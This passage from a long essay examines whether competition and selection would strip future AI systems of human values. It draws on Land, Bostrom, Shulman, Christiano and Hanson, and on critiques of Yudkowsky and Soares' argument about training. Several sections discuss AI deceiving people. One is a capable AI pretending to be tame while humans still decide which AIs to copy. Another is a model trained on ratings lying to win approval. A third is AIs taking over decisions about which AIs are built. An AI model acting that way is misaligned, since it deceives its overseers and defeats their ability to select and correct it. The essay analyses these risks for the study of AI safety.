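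Pollack finds Land's history of values plausible, but he does not accept that it determines what anyone should want. If nature has no purpose, he writes, he is free to choose any goals, such as loving his neighbour. That is a fair reply to someone who tells him to welcome his replacement by machines, but it doesn't address the prediction that people with such goals will be outcompeted.

Land's own historical account gives a better reason to doubt the prediction. If evolution turns means into ends, it has done so with many means of leaving descendants, including sweetness, friendship, revenge and music, and only some of these make anyone more intelligent. So even if all final goals come from exaggerated means, we should expect them to vary widely, with intelligence as one among many.

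### The argument from the cost of narrow goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which lumpenspace published in April 2026, is the most careful recent defence of Land's view. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A fairly stupid AI with money and access to automated laboratories could do enormous harm, and lumpenspace thinks most of the near-term danger probably comes from such systems. But he denies that a superintelligence that reflects on itself and keeps improving would stay devoted to a "thin" goal it picked up in training, such as making paperclips.

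One can reconstruct his argument in five steps:

1. A highly intelligent agent states its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so it has to reinterpret the goal whenever that picture changes.
2. Reinterpreting a thin goal takes effort, and so does protecting it from revision.
3. An agent that wants intelligence and more options for their own sake avoids much of this cost.
4. Intelligence helps in every environment, so this agent's advantage always points the same way.
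5. So if agents compete and improve themselves for long enough, the winners will be those that mainly pursue greater intelligence.

For the second step, a paperclip maximiser has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, and go on wanting paperclips after it learns that it wants them only because of an accident of training. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, while competing with rivals that accept them. The essay calls this combined burden an "alignment tax" and accepts that a paperclip maximiser could bear it. It claims only that the maximiser might lose a ruthless race to rivals without that burden.

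But the essay never estimates what share of its resources an AI would lose by having a goal that doesn't serve capability. If the loss were one part in a million, the formula gives about nine million rounds for a rival without that loss to grow from a 1% share to 99%. The loss might be smaller still for an AI that puts off making paperclips and behaves like its rivals in the meantime. In reply, lumpenspace says that selection tests whether an agent's motives hold up through repeated reflection and unforeseen changes, so being able to treat intelligence as a means for a while is not enough.

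The third step seems weaker than he thinks, because "intelligence" also needs reinterpreting. An AI that wants more intelligence has to decide whether that means better predictions, faster learning, deeper mathematics or more minds, and its answer may change as its understanding of the world changes. An AI might want something that physics defines more clearly, such as usable energy, but then it would want a resource rather than intelligence.

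The essay cites human history as weak evidence that goals expand when intelligence grows. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley became the urge to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the desire for status led to rockets and category theory. These examples suggest that a narrow drive can grow into something nobody would expect from its origins. They are much weaker evidence that drives grow towards capability, since the essay also notes that people care about dead strangers and fictional characters, and that some ruin their lives over chess.

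To his credit, lumpenspace lists what would count against him:

- More capable models keep the literal targets of their training through major changes in their picture of the world.
- AIs that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals and do not drift towards gaining more options.
- In complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs.
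- A singleton locks in a thin goal before selection can act.

Only the third of these directly tests whether competition favours the pursuit of intelligence. The first, second and fourth are about how a single mind changes, and the fifth is about whether competition lasts. Even the third leaves out an important kind of rival, an agent that copies itself using few resources but is neither clever nor devoted to anything.

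### Would selection favour intelligence?

Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, or holds more resources, in the next round. Intelligence often helps with that, but so do many other things. In reply, lumpenspace argues that evolution never selects for reproduction in the abstract, only for particular solutions to particular problems. A claw or a shell solves a problem in one niche, meaning one way of making a living in one environment, while intelligence solves problems in any niche, including new ones. For this reason lumpenspace calls intelligence "fitness across niches". On this view, a system that merely filled space with copies of itself would stop improving, and better systems would overrun it.

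One reader answered by pointing to ants, which are enormously successful because they suit their particular surroundings, even though evolution adjusts them slowly. Small AI agents could adapt much faster. They might copy themselves using very few resources and take useful tricks from competitors far more reliably than animals can share DNA. In such a world, fairly simple, quickly changing agents might beat very clever ones by being "fast, numerous, and varied".

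The author replies that ants are not competing with us to rule the part of the universe reachable from Earth. If they were, humans could change their environment "on a whim" faster than the ants could adapt. That is doubtful even for real ants. The United States government spent years in the twentieth century trying to eradicate the imported fire ant, but the ant kept spreading. The author also shifts from asking which type becomes more numerous to asking which would win a war. A few very clever agents might be able to destroy many simple ones, but they would have to find it worth the effort.

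The dispute is about whether greater intelligence makes an agent grow faster for each unit of computing power it uses. Suppose a simple agent uses one unit and earns enough to have 1.05 units the next day, while a clever agent uses 1,000 units and has 1,040 the next day. The clever agent gains more in total, 40 units against 0.05, but the simple agent grows faster, at 5% a day against 4%. Simple agents would go from 1% of all computing power to 99% in about 960 days. If the clever agent's intelligence earned it slightly more, giving it 1,060 units the next day, clever agents would take over instead.

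Selection favours more intelligence only while the benefits of the extra thinking outweigh the resources it takes. Human intelligence has brought extremely large benefits, since it gave our species access to resources no other animal could use. New technology may keep offering such benefits for a long time, and rival powers in space might need excellent strategists. But if civilisation eventually learned nearly all the useful technology there is, extra intelligence would have less left to discover. The best competitors might then be probes just clever enough to travel, copy themselves and use up whatever they find.

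Even among humans, the most educated people do not have the most children. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) cites research that found 35% lower reproductive success among women with a university education than among women with less than seven years of schooling. In a 1953 study, Hutterite women, whose religious community opposes birth control, had nine children on average. These figures show that what makes people more capable does not necessarily lead them to have more children, although education is not the same as intelligence and the figures reflect particular places and times.

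Bostrom argues that people today are out of balance with their environment. If they wanted as many descendants as possible, men would donate sperm and women eggs as often as they could, and hardly anyone does. Our desires evolved in conditions that have since changed, and selection has not had time to adapt them to the new ones. This also undermines rockets and chess as evidence for Land's view. Those examples show what clever minds do when competition for descendants is weak, which may be very different from what they would do after long and intense selection.

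The same reasoning counts against intelligence as a final goal. An AI that spent 1% of its resources learning things it would never use, for the love of learning, would fall behind as fast as an AI that spent 1% on poetry. If competition were fierce enough to remove the love of poetry, it would also remove any love of intelligence beyond what helped an AI compete. On this view, Land is right that competition can eliminate final goals, but wrong that intelligence would survive as one.

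### Complexity without anyone to enjoy it

That conclusion is little comfort to anyone hoping for a human-centred handover, because human values could lose to simple copiers as easily as to an intelligence maximiser. They could even disappear while the world kept becoming more complex and intelligent. Bostrom describes two ways this might happen, to argue against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will keep producing good things because it has produced minds, language and reason.

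In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", people learn to scan human brains and run them as software. These uploaded minds copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate mental abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can buy it from a specialist company. It can also hire a language module to express its thoughts and an executive module to manage its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so competition pushes minds to standardise. Some uploads do their own thinking because they enjoy it, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

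The final result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its large structures to companies and states, which we value only for what they do for people. He thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans. It would be a disaster if the machines had no experiences, because the wealth would then benefit nobody.

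This scenario assumes that separate modules would outcompete whole minds. Bostrom allows that they might not. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed with, in which case the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to expect this, because the human mind's design may be best only for brains made of neurons.

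The scenario also counts against Land's prediction. He expects competition to produce an agent that wants intelligence above everything else, but a world of modules may contain no such agent. Customers would buy intelligence when they needed it, and the whole system could be extremely capable without any part of it wanting to be.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose nearly everything that makes their lives worth living. Humans enjoy jokes, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and these tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help uploads. The fittest worker might be one that works nonstop at dull, repetitive tasks to improve some measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

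Fast copying makes both scenarios easier to imagine. People have children slowly and often choose to have few, so over the past two centuries economies have grown faster than populations and average incomes have risen. An uploaded mind could copy itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads might double in days. No economy could keep growing that fast, even if it expanded into space at the speed of light. Unless society limited copying, incomes would fall to the minimum an upload needs to keep running, and anyone who spent time or money on fun would struggle to survive.

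Art and humour might not survive as signals. A peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy peacock can bear such a burden, and human wit may have evolved partly to impress others in a similar way. But many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. Uploads might also have more efficient ways to prove what they can do. Banks already trust financial records more than an expensive watch, and an upload could let an auditor inspect its mind. Displays that did survive might not be worth having, since gang violence can also be a signal.

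Bostrom calls the agents whose lives contain what we value "eudaemonic" and says others could outcompete them in two senses. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in numbers as large as before, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. The second outcome would be much better for the survivors, but he still thinks it would be a disaster, because others would use nearly all the resources of space for things that nobody values.

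Bostrom says we have no strong reason for or against expecting something like these scenarios by default. If they are the default, a society could try to change the payoffs, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole minds. But a state that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals, and selection would resume between states. He therefore thinks only a singleton could control evolution for long.

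The damage might also begin well before anyone lost the competition. Powers that expected rivals to overtake them might give up art and leisure to avoid falling behind.

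## Could an AI keep a goal that gives it no competitive advantage?

The humane AIs lost the contest for contracts because they spent some of their effort on their values in every round. A "patient" AI would want the same things as a humane AI, but put all its effort into winning until it had no rivals left to fear. When a patient AI competes with a lean AI, each earns 100 units. Neither type can displace the other, because selection acts on what agents do, and these two do the same things until the competition ends.

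Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this reply to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. Christiano's *Why might the future be good* (2013) developed it into a prediction that natural selection will favour patience. Suppose two investment funds both earn 5% a year. The first reinvests everything, and the second spends 1% of its holdings each year. After 500 years, the first has about 150 times as much as the second, whether it is saving for paperclips or for a happy society around another star.

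Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked like this so far. Animals rarely plan backwards from distant outcomes, so they evolved more immediate drives. People also pass on their values inaccurately. Children grow up with ideas of their own, and a charitable foundation drifts towards the values of whoever it can hire. An AI that planned far ahead and copied its goal exactly would have neither problem, so Christiano expects selection among such AIs not to favour one ultimate goal over another.

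The economist Robin Hanson makes what sounds like the opposite prediction in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He thinks that with enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they simply want more descendants. Evolution has given us a jumble of habits and desires, and he expects a single abstract goal to guide behaviour better in changing environments. People may prefer to use their resources to pursue other values, but he thinks people like them will then make up a shrinking share of the future.

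The two predictions imply the same behaviour for as long as everyone has to compete. An AI that wants a happy galaxy has to work out that it must win first, but a good planner can do that with almost no extra effort. The predictions differ once someone can safely stop competing. Christiano's AI would then start building what it wants, while Hanson's would go on reproducing.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

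Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians stopped at every star to build a happy society, they would fall behind. Shulman thinks they would instead expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then turn to making people happy.

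The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry the plan. A probe that can land, build copies of itself and launch them already needs an AI, star maps and a vast technical library. Shulman supposes that instructions for later might add one part in a billion to this data. They could be as simple as an order to obey later messages. Since data is only a small part of a probe's mass, the extra load might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, a distance light crosses in less than four days. Luck would matter far more, because a meteorite or an awkward gap between stars could delay either side by much longer.

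By the compounding rule, a type with an edge of one in a trillion would need about 9 trillion rounds to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. Suppose each round is a hop of one light year, which is shorter than the distance between most neighbouring stars. Crossing 10 billion light years would then take only 10 billion rounds, which would raise the Locusts' share from 1% to about 1.01%.

The argument therefore depends on the reachable universe being finite. Space is expanding and carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light years. If unclaimed resources were endless, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. If they travelled one part in a trillion faster, they would be a trillion light years ahead after a trillion trillion light years.

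A reader of Shulman's post asked whether he had considered the wrong disadvantage, since a star that the Eudaimonians use to make people happy is not producing probes, while the Locusts use every star to produce them. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would build probes first too, and switch to making people happy as the benefit of more probes declined. They might even dismantle whole solar systems for a little extra speed, because reaching more galaxies would leave them with more in the end. As the free galaxies ran out, they would have less reason to do this, and would stop well before using up the last ones.

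So the Eudaimonians keep their goal by waiting, but they may have to destroy part of what they wanted to use. Shulman still thinks the stakes are high, since splitting the universe evenly and without waste could be half as good as having all of it.

### Copying a goal without error

While the Eudaimonians wait, their goal must survive being copied an enormous number of times. Computers can copy information much more reliably than living things can. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. If the machine keeps three copies and uses the majority value, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies flip between checks, a chance of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 10^17. Bostrom adds that designers could encrypt a replicator's control system so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the replicator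 rather than just alter its goal.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. They also think people could build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Preserving a goal in a mind that learns is harder than preserving a file. Bostrom expects that minds which swap parts, gain abilities or meet new ideas may come to want things nobody foresaw. Preventing this might require a society to ban experiment and change, and he considers such a fossilised world undesirable in itself. A change in how an agent understands the world can also force it to reinterpret a goal it has stored perfectly.

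One remedy is to keep an old copy of the AI as a judge. The web version of *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests preserving whole minds and asking them about each new situation. Bostrom proposes a "safety pact", in which a mind about to change itself gives trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to undo the change. But a copy that never learns may eventually fail to understand what it is judging, and letting it learn may cause it to drift too.

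Checking also takes resources, and Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, points out that a rival that does not care what its successors want would save those resources. A reader of Christiano's essay had a similar worry about the near future, that the AIs with stable goals that people manage to build in time might be too inefficient to compete with messier designs, even if they would do well without rivals. Christiano replied that an AI unable to reason about the future would be a weak competitor in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory. He thought people would probably handle the transition, but he would not put the chance as high as 90%.

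### The price of patience

Another reader of Shulman's post agreed with the strategy but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. A sceptic doubted that anyone would pay to launch probes for the sake of happiness billions of years away. Shulman answered that people would be unlikely to support a project to create Locusts, while probes with a further purpose could help defend their makers or send back information.

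Some goals are easier to postpone than others. A simple paperclip maximiser values a paperclip in 10 billion years as much as one today, but humans want many things soon and for particular people. Christiano accepts that such preferences will lose their influence, leaving people's hopes for the distant future. He expects these hopes to resemble the moral views people already express, and to be fairly similar across people who have reflected on them.

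An AI that cared about people alive today would have to protect them throughout the competition. Carlsmith lists this among the ways good values could be a handicap. In a civilisation spread across space, protecting them would take a tiny share of the available resources, since all of humanity's present energy use is less than a ten-trillionth of what the Sun gives off. The share could be much larger early on, when AIs are still competing for land and electricity on Earth.

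An AI that competes as hard as its rivals may also have to act against its own goal. The most effective strategy might involve lies, tyranny or suffering workers, and Carlsmith notes that a paperclip maximiser would not mind any of these. One of Shulman's readers imagined probes that could feel, so that each one that ran out of energy would experience something like starving to death. Someone replied that probes are mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, and the reader conceded that the worry was probably too pessimistic. That reply is less reassuring about workers on Earth, which might do a great deal of thinking.

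A patient AI also benefits from its goal only if it eventually reaches a point where it can safely stop competing. If it always had a stronger rival to worry about, it would keep its goal for ever but never act on it, and the world would look the same as if the AI had been a Locust.

### Holding what one has

An AI could keep a goal that gives it no competitive advantage if it could defend its territory with few resources. Assadi gives a historical precedent. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they could not reach those on remote islands such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean. The sea protected the islanders' way of life, which would have lost in open competition with farming.

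Space might protect people in the same way, because its distances make attacks slow and mean they take a lot of resources. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies until nothing can travel between them. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders in space will have the advantage at about 80%, and inferred that ignoring Locusts altogether might lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make claims about wars in space, which seems right because nobody has any experience of them.

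If defence takes a lot of resources, Locusts become a serious problem. Carlsmith examines the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the idea that agents with good values can copy their rivals' strategies and so suffer no disadvantage. The assumption holds reasonably well against a paperclip maximiser, since both sides gather resources the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. It may fail against a Locust that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The Eudaimonians would not want to copy that, because they would have nothing left to use.

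The paperclip maximiser would not want to burn resources either, so it and the Eudaimonians could agree not to. They could not make that agreement with a Locust, because it wants to burn resources. If burning gave the Locusts a 1% advantage in every round, they would need only about 924 rounds to go from 1% to 99%, not 9 trillion. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on how much speed extra fuel can add near the limits of physics. His estimate of the disadvantage of carrying instructions does not settle that.

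Locusts are an extreme case that may never arise, and Carlsmith admits it is a little unfair to choose the most troublesome rival from all possible value systems. But, like Land, he sees competitive pressure towards valuing power for its own sake.

### Ending the competition

People could also try to stop the competition before it reaches space. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" for a future that results from competition and that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may have been one. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, and the larger groups won the land. Assadi describes three ways to avoid such a future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If all of them fail, he finds it hard to see what else could prevent it. For illustration, if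 each had a 50% chance of failing given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

leaving aside extinction and AI takeover.

Agreements sometimes work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Agreements between great powers are harder to maintain because each side may become strong enough to break them. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory accordingly instead of fighting, but the favoured country might use its larger share to demand more.

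AIs might solve this by jointly building machines that enforce the deal, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a trick in the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for a nuclear inspection that looked correct but would pass fake warheads as real ones. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material. Some people expect AIs to prove their good faith by showing each other their code. But Assadi notes that if these AIs resemble today's systems, their code may be about as hard for them to read as our brains are for us.

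Bostrom thinks even a war might end in a lasting peace. If minds could verifiably and permanently bind themselves to an alliance, some of those that cared about happiness might make a favourable deal with the winners that nobody could later break. The alliance would in effect be a singleton. He would rather reach a singleton without the war, and says it could take many forms, from a democratic world government to a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. A singleton could keep control over great distances by giving every probe a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on.

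A singleton, an AI with no rivals, could spend 1% of its resources on poetry without losing anything to a competitor. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that even a ruler of the reachable universe would need a great deal of intelligence to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict.

That is probably true, but it shows only that a singleton would need intelligence as a means. A government needs an army to survive but can still spend most of its budget on schools. To show that a singleton would give up its other goals, one would have to show that security takes all its resources, or that thinking about security changes what it wants.

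Hanson has a different objection. He agrees that a strong government for the whole civilisation could stop evolution, but he thinks that stopping it risks "rot", a slow decay like the one he sees in old organisations and software. The civilisation would keep its inherited values as it declined, and it might eventually meet aliens that had never stopped competing. He does not think preserving those values is worth these risks.

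The human body offers evidence for both sides. It keeps trillions of cells from competing with one another for decades, but it sometimes gets cancer, and it ages and dies. A singleton might age more slowly if it allowed competition within rules, as states do when they let companies compete for customers but not rob one another. It could do little about aliens that were already stronger, but Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.

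A permanent singleton could also be a tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state would have no free neighbours to compare badly with and no rivals to keep up with. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) says it is unclear whether competition or a single government will shape the future, and thinks ending competition would probably not end suffering.

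### Who selects AI systems now

Developers and customers currently do most of the selecting among AI systems, and regulators can keep a product off the market. They all want capable systems, but also ones that follow instructions, don't cause scandals and are pleasant to use. A much more trustworthy model can therefore outcompete one that is slightly more capable. Bostrom points out that how a society is organised partly determines which types count as fit.

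Domestication shows how strong this effect can be. Few dogs would win a fight with a wolf, but dogs now outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one because people fed and bred the animals they liked. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, and within a few decades many of them wagged their tails and sought out human company. Tameness would be useless or dangerous in the wild, but it became an advantage because humans controlled which animals bred.

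But a sufficiently capable AI, unlike a fox, could pretend to be tame for as long as humans decided which AIs to copy. It would be using the patient AI's strategy to pursue a goal that humans would reject. So unless people can inspect AIs' goals directly, selection by humans is much better evidence of how AIs will behave under supervision than of what they want. Hanson expects something similar under any government. If rulers decided who could reproduce, evolution would favour people who were good at pleasing them.

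Domestication also lasts only as long as the breeder stays in charge. Maize can hardly spread its own seeds, so it would soon disappear without farmers. Human selection of AI would weaken if a war or commercial race forced buyers to care only about performance, or if people could no longer judge the AIs' work. It would end if AIs controlled most of the money and decided what to copy. At Carlsmith's talk, someone suggested that markets would reward AIs for giving people what they want. He answered that markets serve whoever has the resources to pay, and would work just as well for trades between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser.

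A handover would give AIs much of the power to decide which AIs to build and copy, since those decisions are among the highest-stakes of all. People who rely on human selection to keep AIs friendly therefore need something to replace it after the handover.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks competition could lead a society of many AIs to develop values we would recognise. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Even among plankton, which compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, no single species has taken over, because when one becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it.

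He says this would require the AIs to have roughly equal power, chances to gain from trade, and memories of how others had behaved. They would also have to be too limited to calculate the best move every time, so that rules like "do not steal" saved them effort. He concedes that AIs may not meet these conditions. Some could become far more powerful than the rest, they might merge instead of trading, or they might have enough computing power to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them.

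A commenter in *When does competition lead to recognisable values* gives the familiar reply that a competent AI can cooperate and explore without valuing friendship or curiosity. The argument that a patient AI could keep its goal under competition supports this reply. If selection doesn't favour an AI that only wants to expand over one that waits to make people happy, it doesn't favour a true friend over a calculating one either. Competition might favour real friendship where pretending takes a lot of effort or is easy to detect, but we can count on that less as AIs become more capable.

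### What else would survive

Nearly everything that could protect a human-friendly goal would also protect a goal of making paperclips. Error correction can preserve any stored goal. A patient AI can wait to make paperclips as easily as it can wait to make people happy, and defence that takes few resources protects whoever arrives first. A singleton would keep whatever goal it had when it took power. Competition fierce enough to eliminate an AI that wants paperclips would also threaten one that wants flourishing, since both eventually want to spend resources on something other than competing.

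Critics of handover therefore need to point to a relevant difference if they claim that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for billions of years but an AI with human values would inevitably lose them. If optimists argue that an AI can keep human values under competition, they cannot also expect competition to correct a bad goal, so the goals that training instils matter even more.

Human values are harder for an AI to keep than a goal like maximising paperclips, because they are more complicated, concern people who are alive now and forbid some of the most effective ways to win. But humans are choosing the first AIs, and hardly anyone is trying to build a paperclip maximiser. AIs with different long-term goals could also make deals to avoid waste, so AIs with human values might keep a share of the future without defeating every rival. The size of that share would depend partly on how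 many early AIs had goals people could recognise as their own.

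## Would training on human material give an AI human-like goals?

The goals of the first powerful AIs will depend largely on how developers train them. Today's most capable systems are built on language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so an optimist can hope that they will come to care about what people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't. Their argument about training is the main support for the premise that training does not reliably produce human goals rather than other possible ones.

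### How a language model is made

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network processes human writing and gives a probability to every word that might come next. A program then nudges each weight in whichever direction would have made the actual next word more likely. This method is called gradient descent, and the program repeats it billions of times. The model's error is usually measured as −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the actual next word. If a passage begins "The jury found her not" and continues with "guilty", a model that gave "guilty" a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69. If the nudges raise that probability to 0.8, the error falls to 0.22.

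After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text in almost any style. Developers then reward the behaviour they want. People or other AI models rate its answers, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers also reward it for solving mathematics problems and other tasks a computer can check. Heylighen points out that ratings alone could never teach a model what it knows, because people would have to judge too many answers. Most of its knowledge therefore comes from predicting text.

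An AI could acquire goals at several stages. To predict people well, a model has to learn how people with all sorts of goals talk and act, and it might acquire some of those goals itself. Rewards for pleasant answers might give it a stable, friendly character, or a desire for high ratings. Rewards for completing long tasks might make it value task completion for its own sake, along with things that usually help, such as staying switched on. Its goals could also change later, if it rewrites itself or builds a successor.

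### The case for alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Training changes a model's weights according to its outward behaviour.
2. Many different sets of inner drives would produce the same behaviour during training.
3. So training leaves open which drives the model ends up with, and the likeliest result is a complicated mixture.
4. When the AI becomes more intelligent or gains new options, drives that used to produce the same behaviour start to produce different behaviour.
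5. Hardly any of the possible mixtures would lead a superintelligence to build a future that is good for humans.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, or it might instead like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, so a painted barn does not show which of them the AI has. If it liked bright colours and could later give itself as many as it wanted, it might never paint another barn.

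*IABIED Book Review* describes a similar case in a small system, a 2022 experiment with a video game called CoinRun. During training, researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin that they always put at the end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

The book's main example is human evolution. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they found energy-rich food. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) explains that evolution led them to this food by giving them a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. Once people could make food to suit their tastes, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win people's approval might use its new powers to drug them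 into expressing happiness. Or it might have some stranger preference, which it could best satisfy with something very unlike human flourishing.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, mention how few people donate sperm or eggs. They also ran an online poll about a superbeing who offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. Since humans have 46 chromosomes, that is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children (1,000,000 / 46). About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares say not to take the poll too seriously, and about half the respondents accepted, so it suggests that people care only partly about spreading their genes, and for mixed reasons.

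The first four steps concern how hard an AI's drives are to predict. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson reviews the book and summarises the argument as the claim that knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want outside the conditions of its training. *IABIED Book Review* argues that you can still be confident an AI will want something terrible, just as you can be nearly certain that your lottery number will lose without knowing which number will win.

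The lottery comparison relies on every ticket having the same small chance, but training on human writing makes some goals more likely than others. The two sides dispute how strongly it favours human goals. The fifth step therefore needs evidence about training, and Yudkowsky and Soares draw much of theirs from the comparison with evolution.

### Does the comparison with evolution hold?

Humans could not have evolved to aim directly at spreading their genes, because nobody had the concept. Yudkowsky made this point himself in a 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but it doesn't have to if fat tastes good. Biologists developed the modern idea of genetic fitness only in the twentieth century, long after people had their tastes for sugar, sex and music.

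Language models learn things in a different order. Carlsmith argues in a 2025 essay on the book, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, that a model learns what people mean by "honesty", "helpfulness" and "harm" during pre-training, before developers start rewarding it for good behaviour. The rewards can then attach to concepts the model already has. He accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks that learning it early makes the concept more likely to shape the model's motives.

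This is a real difference, and it removes one of the main reasons why human desires came apart from genetic fitness. But pre-training also teaches a model what people approve of, and rewards could attach to that instead. Suppose a model scores its possible answers by

score = w × h + (1 − w) × a

where h is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one, a is 1 if the person rating the answer will approve and 0 if not, and w is a number between 0 and 1. As long as raters approve of all the honest answers and no others, h always equals a, and every value of w gives the same scores. Training can't distinguish a model that cares only about honesty (w = 1) from one that cares only about approval (w = 0). Later, the model may have to choose between an unwelcome truth, which scores w, and a welcome lie, which scores 1 − w. It will lie if w is less than one-half.

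Developers can rule out low values of w by rewarding unwelcome truths during training, but only where raters can recognise them as true. The wrong goal in this example isn't alien, since many people care more about approval than honesty.

Training also gives much more detailed feedback than evolution does. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think this difference ruins the analogy between the two. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics have told them its work will destroy the world. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare evolution to designing a learning program and then letting it train a network without oversight, which would make the result harder to predict. Quintin Pope had made much the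 same objection in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and they write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. That left too little room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Genes that made people real friends were a simpler way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it can make an AI behave in a friendly way in every training situation without making it a real friend.

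Detailed feedback gives developers more control over what a model does in training, but it may also put less pressure on the model to do those things for a simple, general reason. How much less is uncertain. Some researchers think that networks trained by gradient descent tend to develop simple internal structures that work well in new cases, which *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) calls the simplicity bias hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some such bias exists but think it is much weaker than evolution's.

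Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training with a human upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case the training produces the intended value. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because experience changes the child's brain directly. But the child is born with a human brain, including a desire to belong and a tendency to copy adults, which a network of random weights lacks. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training with animal breeding, in which people choose the traits deliberately. Breeders, like AI developers, can notice a bad result and correct it, but both mostly select for what they can see.

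The comparison with evolution still partly holds. Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, so evolution is in effect a slow and wasteful form of gradient descent. Both processes select for results, and neither requires anyone to understand the mind it produces. Human evolution therefore shows that such a process can produce a mind that cares about something other than what it was selected for. But it is a single case, and it lacked the concepts and supervision that language models have, so it is weak evidence of how often this will happen.

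### Counting the good cases

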